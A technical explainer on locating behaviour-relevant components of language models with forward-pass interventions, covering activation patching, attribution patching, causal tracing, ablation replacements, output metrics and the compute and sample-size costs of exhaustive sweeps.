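# Locating behaviour-relevant components with forward-pass interventions only

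## Components, interventions and what is missing without gradients

Localization means finding which parts of a neural network a particular behaviour depends on. The usual test is an intervention, in which a researcher overwrites one internal value partway through a run, lets the run finish and measures how much the output changes. This change is the part's effect, and a large effect is evidence that the behaviour depends on that part. Localization belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts people can understand. It is useful partly because someone who knows which parts produce a behaviour may be able to monitor or edit them.

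Each test takes one forward pass, a run of the model from input to output, and large models have many parts to test. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a sweep over the smaller parts would take millions or billions of passes. The standard solution is to estimate every effect at once with a single gradient calculation. Forward-only localization uses forward passes alone, and it is the only option for some models and deployments where gradients are unavailable. Most experiments on forward-only methods, however, used ordinary models whose gradients were available.

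### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use, each vector has 768 numbers. Each token's vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position, and every later part of the model reads from the stream and adds to it.

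The model is a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps. If $x$ is the residual stream on entering the layer, then

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

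Each block only adds to the state, so the final state is the starting vector plus everything the blocks added. It therefore makes sense to ask how much any one addition mattered.

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel to move information between positions, and their outputs add up. At each position, a head compares a query vector with key vectors from the positions it can attend to, which gives a set of weights. The head then uses these weights to mix value vectors, multiplies the mix by an output projection matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

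The feed-forward block processes each position separately and is made up of neurons. Each neuron has one set of weights that determines how strongly it responds to the current state of the stream, and a second set that is the vector it adds to the stream in proportion to that response. The response is the neuron's activation, but researchers also use "activation" for the value of any internal part during a run.

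A component is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron or, in image networks, a convolutional filter. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Kramár and colleagues describe the model as a graph of components and note that a whole layer can count as one, but they mostly work with much smaller components, down to a single neuron at a single token position.

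### How a gradient scores every component at once

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number inside the model. Each slope is how fast the output measure would change if that number rose slightly while everything else stayed fixed. Software computes all the slopes in one backward pass, which starts from the output and works back through the same operations, applying the chain rule at each. Training uses the slopes for the weights, which are the numbers the model has learned, while localization uses the slopes for the activations.

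Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses these slopes as a substitute for activation patching, which replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another. The two runs use different prompts. In Nanda's example, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a good model continues with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right continuation becomes "John". The output measure is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

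Write $L$ for the output measure, $n_{\text{clean}}$ for a component's activation on the clean prompt and $n_{\text{corr}}$ for its activation on the corrupted one. Activation patching puts $n_{\text{corr}}$ into the clean run and measures the change in $L$. Attribution patching predicts that change from the first-order Taylor expansion, which treats $L$ as a straight line around the clean run:

$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{corr}} - n_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n_{\text{clean}}}$$

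The estimate multiplies the change in activation by the gradient and sums over the component's numbers. Suppose a component has two numbers, which go from (1.0, 0.5) on the clean prompt to (0.4, 0.7) on the corrupted one, and the gradient on the clean prompt is (2, −1). The changes are −0.6 and 0.2, so the estimate is −1.2 − 0.2 = −1.4. Patching this component should lower the lead of "Mary" over "John" by about 1.4. Kramár and colleagues use this version. Nanda patched in the opposite direction, putting clean activations into the corrupted run, and so took the gradient on the corrupted run.

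One forward pass on each prompt supplies the activations of every component, one backward pass supplies all the gradients, and the rest of the formula is multiplication. Nanda compared the computation needed to patch every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Direct patching takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much computation as four, roughly 30,000 times less. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) showed in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the same formula works for the connections between components.

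Attribution patching relies on a linear approximation, which can be inaccurate when the function is curved, so researchers often use its estimates only to choose which components to patch directly. Syed and colleagues also point out that it fails when researchers measure effects by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the patched model's output probabilities have moved from the unmodified ones. The divergence is zero at the unmodified run and can never be negative, so that run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore gives every component a score of zero, even in a fully differentiable model. Changing the output measure fixes this. Direct patching doesn't have the problem because it measures the divergence after an actual change.

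### Computation in steps

A harder case is a model that itself has no useful slopes. The simplest example is rounding to the nearest whole number, whose graph is a staircase with a slope of zero almost everywhere and no defined slope at the jumps. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (Le, 2026) lists hard thresholds, quantization (the use of low-precision numbers) and discrete routing (a hard choice that sends the input down one path) as operations that can produce such flat regions and jumps. If every route from a component to the output passes through such a staircase, the slope used in the attribution score is zero almost everywhere, so the score is too, whatever the component does.

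Overwriting an activation can still reveal an effect here, because the change has a finite size and can be large enough to cross a jump. Le measured how much size matters in a network with 8-bit integer quantization by comparing the loss (the training error) at pairs of nearby weight settings. At a distance of 0.00001, 99.5% of the pairs had exactly the same loss, compared with 1.6% in a smooth control network. At a distance of 0.001, only 0.04% of the quantized network's pairs did. Le changed weights, whereas patching changes activations, but small changes fail for the same reason in both cases.

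The straight-through estimator and surrogate gradients work around the missing gradients by keeping the hard step in the forward pass and using an invented, smoother slope for it in the backward pass. These methods train networks successfully, and one could feed their slopes into the attribution formula. However, the slopes would describe a smoothed stand-in for the model, so experiments would have to test how well they rank the real model's components.

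*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces EGG, a language model that computes entirely in discrete steps. Its weights are all 8-bit integers, and its activations stay in integer formats throughout. It divides by shifting bits and discarding the remainder, or by using a lookup table. It has no activation functions in the usual sense, because clipping results to the range from −127 to 127 provides enough nonlinearity. Gradients are undefined in this model because integer values cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts.

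The team trained EGG with evolution strategies, a method that makes many randomly perturbed copies of the weights, scores each copy with forward passes and moves the weights towards the perturbations that scored well. The largest run used 1,048,576 perturbations per update and reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text. The team also trained a floating-point transformer of the same depth and width with backpropagation on the same batch size. It reached 3.58, but the EGG run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

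EGG is a limited test bed for localization. It has six layers and about 4.9 million parameters, by the paper's formula, and it predicts single characters. It is also a recurrent network, which carries a state from one character to the next instead of using attention, so it has no attention heads. A researcher would intervene on its layers, its recurrent and feed-forward blocks, and the individual units in those blocks.

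Whether a model is differentiable depends on the arithmetic of its forward pass, not on whether it was trained with gradients. Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies to tune RWKV-7, an ordinary floating-point language model, and compared the result with GRPO, which requires gradients, on the same model. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, applied the same family of methods to language models of up to 14 billion parameters. They also proved that the average update equals the true gradient when the objective is quadratic, and differs from it only by higher-order terms when the objective is smooth and the perturbations are small. A researcher with the weights of such a model and a suitable machine can run attribution patching as usual.

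Low-precision weights also need not prevent attribution patching. The method needs gradients with respect to activations, and a layer that multiplies floating-point activations by rounded, frozen weights is still smooth in those activations. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) relied on this in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, where they sent gradients back through a frozen model with 4-bit weights to train a small add-on. Gradients become a problem when the model rounds the activations too.

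### Missing software and missing memory

A model can be differentiable even if the program running it cannot compute its gradients. In August 2026 Geyko and colleagues read the source code of eleven inference and training programs to see whether each could backpropagate through quantized weights. Six could not: four (MNN, LiteRT, TVM and Core ML) supported training only on floating-point weights, and two (MLC-LLM and ncnn) did not support training at all. Three others could, but only by first converting the weights back to higher precision. Apple's MLX had a fast routine for this, but it was faulty and no other code called it, so MLX used a slower one. The backward pass reads each weight matrix in the opposite direction from inference, and programs built for inference have had little reason to support this. A chip designed only for inference could have the same limit in hardware, but the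 audit did not cover hardware.

The lack of gradients is an engineering limitation, and a researcher who has the weights can often get around it by loading them into another program that computes gradients. The copy may not behave identically if the deployed version rounds differently or uses its own routines, in which case findings on the copy may not carry over.

Memory is the remaining obstacle. A forward pass can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again, so they must be kept. Geyko and colleagues measured peak memory for a model with 3 billion parameters on an iPhone 17 Pro, where the operating system stops any app that uses more than about 6 GB. The model used 2.3 GB for 32 tokens and 4.7 GB for 256, and at 512 tokens the system killed the process. With checkpointing, which stores only some activations and recomputes the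 others, the model used 4.1 GB for 1,024 tokens, but training was 15 to 23% slower where they could compare the two. Even with checkpointing, a model with 8 billion parameters failed at 512 tokens.

These memory limits affect localization less than training. Full training also stores a gradient and two further values for every weight, which attribution patching doesn't need because it changes no weights. Sarkar and colleagues, for example, could not run GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model because of the memory its optimizer needed. Prompt pairs also tend to be short, which reduces memory use; Nanda's has about fifteen tokens. Memory is still a barrier on small devices, with long prompts, or where the model barely fits for inference.

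### What access the remaining methods need

Forward-only methods need no backward pass, but they still need access to the model's internal states. Activation patching needs the most access, because the researcher must read a component's activation in one run and write it into another. Inference programs do not always allow this. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *vLLM Hook v1* that vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, gives users no way to read or change internal states. Their plug-in lets users do both. Its ready-made tools can read the queries and keys of chosen heads, but the only tool that changes a run acts on the hidden states of whole layers. Another plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, supports models of up to a trillion parameters but works only on the residual stream. With tools like these, a researcher can test layers and positions immediately but must write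 more code to overwrite a single head or neuron.

A researcher with access only to the weights can run a cruder test. Setting a head's output projection to zero removes the head's contribution, and setting a neuron's outgoing weights to zero does the same for the neuron. This is a form of ablation, the removal of a component's information, and the researcher needs only to run the altered model and compare outputs. Weights can also be changed inside serving software. Sarkar and colleagues did this in vLLM, though they had to keep track of how it merges the query, key and value matrices into one block. However, zeroed weights remove a component's contribution at every token position at once, and they cannot supply the activation it would have had on another prompt. Finding where in a sentence a component matters, or which of two details it carries, requires access to activations.

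The researcher also has to measure the output. The difference between two tokens' scores shows small effects, while the generated text changes only when an effect is large enough to change which token the model chooses. Some services return token probabilities with the text, which allows finer measurement. But patching and ablation require overwriting the model's internal activations, which neither text nor probabilities make possible. With only these outputs, the researcher can change the prompt and compare the replies but can't intervene on individual components.

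## How patching and causal tracing measure one component

Activation patching measures a component's effect with three forward passes. The first runs the model on the clean prompt, and the researcher saves the component's activation. The second runs it on the corrupted prompt to get a baseline output. The third repeats the corrupted run but replaces the component's activation with the saved one, so the model computes everything downstream from the new value. If this moves the output back towards the clean answer, the component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

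### A worked example

In this example, the clean prompt is "City: Barcelona, Country:", which a good model continues with "Spain", and the corrupted prompt is "City: Beijing, Country:", which it continues with "China". The two city names should have the same number of tokens so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The output measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score (logit) for "Spain" minus its raw score for "China". The component being measured is one layer's feed-forward block at the city name. The numbers in this example are invented.

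| Run | Score for "Spain" | Score for "China" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Barcelona) | 14.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Corrupted (Beijing) | 9.0 | 13.0 | −4.0 |
| Corrupted, with the block's clean activation | 11.0 | 12.0 | −1.0 |
| Clean, with the block's corrupted activation | 13.2 | 8.7 | 4.5 |

Restoring the clean activation raises the difference from −4 to −1, an effect of 3. Raw effects are hard to compare between prompts, so researchers often divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

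$$\text{restored fraction} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corr}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corr}}} = \frac{-1 - (-4)}{6 - (-4)} = 0.3$$

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the full clean result. The ratio works for any numerical output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), for example, applies it to a model that predicts numbers from tables. The last row of the table shows a patch in the other direction, which lowers the clean run's difference by 1.5, or 15% of the gap.

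Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect over many prompt pairs, because one pair is a small sample and they care about the effect's size rather than its direction. Under this definition, a component that raises the measure on some pairs and lowers it on others can have a contribution of nearly zero. Taking the absolute value on each pair before averaging avoids this.

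Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts. The pair above finds components that handle the city's identity. A component that detects that "Country:" calls for the name of a country has much the same activation in both runs, so swapping it does almost nothing, however essential it is. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that changing the pair changes what patching finds. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, while patching between the English sentence and its Italian translation finds where it represents the language. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses two pairs to study how models count letters. Both start with a question about the number of a's in "apple"; one changes the word to "ada", and the other changes the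 letter to p.

The choice of which words to corrupt can determine whether patching detects a known component. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched every attention head in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about John and Mary, where the model must name the person who receives the object. Earlier manual work had found three heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of John, they detected at most one of the three. When they instead corrupted the first mention of John and the name Mary, five of their six combinations of settings detected all three, but none detected the heads that steer the copying.

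### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of patching that needs no second prompt, to study how models recall facts, such as "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown". The corrupted run uses the same prompt, but the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens (here "The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, which is usually enough to hide the subject. The patched run keeps the noise but restores the residual stream at one token after one layer to its value from the clean run. Repeating this for each token and layer shows where restoring the clean value brings the answer back.

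The output measure is $P$, the probability of the correct answer:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corr}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corr}}$$

The average indirect effect is the second quantity averaged over many facts.

The main experiment tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 facts that it already completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points on average, or almost half. This early site was the new finding. Strong effects also appeared in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, but these were expected because the prediction is computed from the final state at that token, so restoring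 that state brings back the clean output by construction.

A hidden state contains everything that earlier layers have added, so a strong effect there does not show which blocks supplied the information. The team therefore restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention blocks separately. Restoring one block at a time had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together and moved this window through the model. At the last subject token, the best window of feed-forward blocks recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the best window of attention blocks. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

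Meng and colleagues also tested which route the information takes. They froze the feed-forward blocks at the last subject token in their corrupted state, then restored hidden states as before. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Freezing attention made no such difference. The restored information in the early layers therefore has to pass through the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers to reach the answer. They concluded that these blocks recall facts about the subject, and tested this by editing their weights.

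The windows limit how precise this result is. Zhang and Nanda repeated the feed-forward experiment one layer at a time and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects, and the peak for single layers was weak. The 6.6 points are the effect of a whole window, so they cannot be credited to the layer at its centre.

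Averaging over 1,000 facts also hides exceptions. Meng and colleagues show that the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows" in "Windows Media Player", although neither is the last token of the name. In some prompts, no subject token had a dominant effect.

### The same test on other models

Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, though attention in the first few layers had more effect in these models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports the same pattern for GPT-J. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both sites in several newer language models, but with attribution patching, which uses gradients.

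Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran causal tracing on 17 models. They found the early feed-forward site in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen and DeepSeek models the largest early effects came from attention. The DeepSeek model they present in detail is a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's outputs, so its result is not independent of the Qwen results.

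All of these models predict text from left to right. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (June 2026), Park and Jo asked whether the early site depends on this direction. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens from the words on both sides. It writes by starting with a row of masks and replacing them with tokens over several steps. Park and Jo compared two such models with left-to-right models of the same size, pairing LLaDA with LLaMA 3 (8 billion parameters) and Dream with Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). Dream's training had started from Qwen's weights. For the diffusion models, they added eight masks to the end of each prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first mask. They used a single forward pass because gradual unmasking would have mixed contributions from different steps.

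All four models had the same two sites. Feed-forward blocks in the early to middle layers accounted for most of the effect at the last subject token, and attention had the largest effect at the late site. In Qwen and Dream, early attention also contributed, to a lesser extent. This contribution was weaker than Choe and colleagues reported for Qwen, but their model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

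The early site was much less pronounced in the diffusion models. Confidence could have explained part of this difference, since tracing gives sharper maps for facts that a model predicts with high probability. Park and Jo therefore compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities. When the clean probability was between 0.4 and 0.5, the peak restored fraction was 78% in LLaMA but 14% in LLaDA, and 77% in Qwen but 35% in Dream. Above 0.9, it was 86% in LLaMA and 49% in LLaDA, and 93% in Qwen and 67% in Dream. The diffusion model had the lower peak at every level of confidence, and Park and Jo concluded that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

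They also checked the location by setting the outputs of ten neighbouring feed-forward blocks to zero. This ranked the layers almost exactly as tracing did, with rank correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. A second check, using a gradient-based score, gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.98. The zeroing test needs only forward passes, so a researcher could use it to check a tracing result on a model without gradients, although every model in these tracing studies was differentiable.

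### Noise or another prompt

Noise is convenient because it works with a single prompt, but it gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data. Zhang and Nanda tested how much this matters by replacing the noise with a token swap, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored five feed-forward blocks at a time at the last subject token. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hard to see with swapped tokens. Across window sizes, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped tokens.

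Meng and colleagues also checked whether their result depended on the choice of corruption. They tried noise with a different distribution and added noise to one more token after the subject, and the maps looked much the same. But every variant still used noise, so the checks could not reveal a problem caused by noise itself. They also found that the noise could be too weak. With one standard deviation of noise instead of three, the model lost so little accuracy that there was hardly any to restore.

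Swapping tokens does not always give weaker effects than adding noise. Zhang and Nanda found peaks up to four times sharper with swaps than with noise when GPT-J did addition and subtraction. They say the two corruptions can point to different places in the model, but they do not claim that the results from noise are wrong.

Zhang and Nanda's evidence that noise disrupts the model comes from the John and Mary sentences. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name put 58% of their attention on "Mary" on average. After a token swap, the pattern was the same with the names exchanged. Under noise, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the values of the heads that steer this copying. This brought back the model's full preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise, presumably because other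 noisy information was still reaching the copying heads. Under some output measures, noise also made a head that normally helps with the task look harmful.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible and using noise only for prompts that have no suitable counterpart. Swapping also helps in a model that computes in integers, such as EGG, because the model computes the replacement activations itself, whereas a researcher would have to round noise to values the model can represent.

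### Restoring a component or breaking it

Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run, which they call noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. They use simple circuits to show why the two tests can give conflicting results.

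If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but breaking A alone destroys the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but breaking A alone does nothing, because B still works. In the Barcelona example, restoring the block recovered 30% of the gap while breaking it lost only 15%, possibly because another component carries some of the same information. Some heads take over when a researcher disables another one.

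A component's position in the network also affects patching results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Breaking either the head or the neuron stops the model from outputting "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone fails, because the word "Peace" is still missing. A late component can therefore pass a sufficiency test even when earlier components do much of the computation.

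A small trained transformer shows the same gap between the two tests. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a model that could copy the last label it had seen. Restoring the clean keys and values of the second layer's attention fully recovered this ability. But the second layer's attention did not need to do the copying, because the first layer had already written the answer into the residual stream.

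*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that the effects of patching and ablation depend on different quantities. Patching changes the output if the component's value differs enough between the two prompts, while ablation changes it if the component contributes enough on the prompt being run. Neither quantity limits the other, so patching a component can change the answer even when no single ablation does.

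Choe and colleagues may have encountered redundant layers. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention had a large effect, but putting corrupted attention back into a restored run barely reduced that effect. They concluded that the second test was too weak. When they set five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token, attention contributed more than the feed-forward blocks. Redundant layers would produce the same results, since a test that breaks one layer leaves the others working.

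### What to put in a component's place

A necessity test needs a replacement value, and a poor choice can do damage unrelated to the component's function. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of harm. Deletion removes the information the component carried, and the researcher wants to measure the effect of this loss. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The replacement may make the rest of the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training.

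The simplest replacement is zero, but zero has no special meaning for most components. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of prompts. Resampling uses its value on another prompt picked at random, and counterfactual ablation uses its value on a matched prompt, as in activation patching. Li and Janson add optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage on average. They prove that no other replacement that ignores the input does less average damage, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, and the best constant does no more than that. They treat any extra damage from other replacements that ignore the input as spoofing.

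The comparison used the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, with attention heads and feed-forward blocks as components. The rank correlation in the table measures how closely each method's ranking of the components matched the counterfactual ranking. The last column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method, for the median component.

| Replacement | How to obtain it | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal damage as a share |
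|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No extra passes | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | Forward passes on many prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | One forward pass on a random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | One forward pass on a matched prompt | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | Gradient descent on the constant | 0.907 | 100% |

By this measure, most of the damage from setting a typical component to zero is unrelated to the information it carried. Counterfactual values did nearly as little damage as the optimal ones, and computing them takes only forward passes. However, someone has to write the matched prompts, which is easy for pairs of names but hard for general behaviours.

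Optimal ablation is the only method in the table that needs gradients. Li and Janson start the constant at the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. A forward-only search, such as evolution strategies, could in principle replace gradient descent, but it would need many passes for each component, and Li and Janson did not try it.

The same limit applies to Li and Janson's version of causal tracing, which replaces the subject's token vectors with a trained constant instead of adding noise. In GPT-2 XL, this version showed a larger contrast between layers. Restoring attention in layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a maximum of 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, where attention seemed to matter little, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Some of the higher peak comes from the design, because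 the constant is trained to maximise how much the restored component recovers, though Li and Janson measured the effects on facts held out of training.

No replacement is entirely neutral. Kramár and colleagues define effects using only values from real prompts, excluding zero and the mean because the model may never produce them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three other common interventions also moved activations away from their natural range, even when the model's behaviour looked right. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved that a component's measured effect also includes interactions with other components, and that these grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. This is another reason to choose prompts that differ as little as possible.

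### How to score the output

The Barcelona example used the logit difference. If the model gives almost no probability to any country other than Spain or China, this difference converts directly into probabilities. Restoring the block then raises the probability of "Spain" from 1.8% to 26.9%, while breaking it in the clean run lowers the probability from 99.8% to 98.9%. The second effect is half the size of the first in logits, but only about a thirtieth of the size in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits because components add to the residual stream, and the logits are roughly linear in the final sum.

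The main result of causal tracing, the special role of the last subject token, depends partly on measuring effects in probability. Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward blocks at every token of the subject in GPT-2 XL. With token swaps, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference.

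Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, because it cannot fall below zero. After a token swap in the John and Mary task, the model gave the right name a probability of 3%, so no head could lower it by more than three percentage points. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With token swaps, probability missed one of the two known harmful heads, while logit difference detected both. When they replaced all the names, the right name's probability started at 0.05%, and probability missed both heads.

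Logit difference has a different weakness. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can look like a recovery. If a patch in the Barcelona example left both countries with a score of 5, the difference would rise from −4 to 0. The restored fraction would be 0.4, higher than for the block that carried information about the city. Looking at the two scores separately would show the problem, because the score for "Spain" would have fallen from 9 to 5.

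Accuracy only records whether the model's top answer is right. Restoring the block leaves "China" scoring slightly higher than "Spain", so its effect on accuracy is zero. Another component with the same effect on the scores could account for the entire change in accuracy if it happened to raise "Spain" above "China". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against using accuracy to find components, though it suits a final check that a set of components can do the task.

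The KL divergence reflects any change in the output probabilities, including changes unrelated to the behaviour. On one task in Llama-3.1-8B, however, *Weight Patching* (2026) found nearly the same heads and neurons with KL divergence as with a score based on the model's internal vectors. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures from the same forward pass, which takes almost no extra compute, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

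## What it costs to test every component

An exhaustive sweep gives every component its own intervention, so it can't overlook a component that matters on its own. Suppose a model has $C$ components, and a researcher tests each one separately at $T$ token positions on $D$ prompt pairs. Each test takes one forward pass, and each pair also needs one clean run and one corrupted run:

$$\text{forward passes} = D \times (C \times T + 2)$$

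If the researcher overwrites a component at all positions at once, $T$ is 1.

The number of components to test depends mostly on how finely the researcher divides the model. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Testing each neuron at each token position involves far more components. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion such combinations in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.6 million neurons at each position.

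| Model and level of detail | Tests per prompt pair | Tests for 100 pairs | Time at 100 passes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layers | 32 | 3,200 | 32 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, heads | 1,024 | 102,400 | 17 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, heads at each of 100 positions | 102,400 | 10 million | 28 hours |
| Chinchilla 70B, neurons | 2.6 million | 260 million | 30 days |
| Chinchilla 70B, neurons at each of 1,024 positions | 2.7 billion | 270 billion | 85 years |

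The speed is an assumption, and a model with 70 billion parameters would need many chips to reach it on long prompts. Sweeps over heads are feasible even for large models, and *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports one on Llama-3.1-70B. Sweeps over neurons at every position would take too much compute, and there are often more connections between components than components.

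The formula applies when one pass is enough to measure the behaviour. If the model has to write out an answer, each test takes one pass per token. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, set each head of Llama-3.1-8B to zero and counted correct answers to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. With 100 problems per head, a sweep requires 102,400 written answers. At 150 tokens an answer, that would be about 15 million passes, though each pass processes only one new token. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports running times for this kind of test. It patched three parts of every layer in four models and let the model write up to 4,096 tokens per test. With 215 test cases, this took from a few hours for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) to about a day per model on a single GPU.

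One sweep may not be enough either. Bair and colleagues also ran a greedy search, which removes the most damaging head, sweeps again with that head gone, and repeats until it has removed five. This takes 5,120 evaluations instead of 1,024. Removing the five heads it found lowered accuracy by 55.4 percentage points, compared with 47.9 for the top five from a single sweep.

### How many prompts each test needs

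The number of prompts, $D$, depends on how precisely the researcher needs to know each effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on the whole pool. If the accuracy is $p$ on $n$ questions, then

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

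The intact Llama-3.1-8B answers 78.5% of the maths problems correctly. With 100 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$, or 4 percentage points. Halving this standard error takes four times as many questions.

| Standard error at 80% accuracy | Questions per head | Answers for 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 100 | 102,400 |
| 2 points | 400 | 409,600 |
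| 1 point | 1,600 | 1.6 million |
| 0.5 points | 6,400 | 6.6 million |

A hundred questions are more than enough to test the most important head, because removing it alone lowers accuracy by 28 points, but too few to test a head whose removal lowers accuracy by 3 points.

An effect is a difference between two accuracies, and both have sampling error. Giving the intact and altered models the same questions reduces the error of the difference, because hard questions are hard for both and much of the variation cancels. Suppose removing a head turns 10 right answers out of 100 into wrong ones and 2 wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. The change per question is −1, 0 or 1, with a variance of $0.12 - 0.08^2 = 0.1136$, so the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points. If each model had answered a different set of 100 questions, it would be about 6 points. The 8-point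 drop is therefore 2.4 standard errors with paired questions, compared with 1.3 without.

Pairing helps less when the model samples its answers at random, because the same model can then give different answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from random answering and from the choice of questions across many pairs of language models, and found that random answering usually contributed more. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect is about 11 points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang expects larger gains for closely related models, and a model with one head removed is very closely related to the original.

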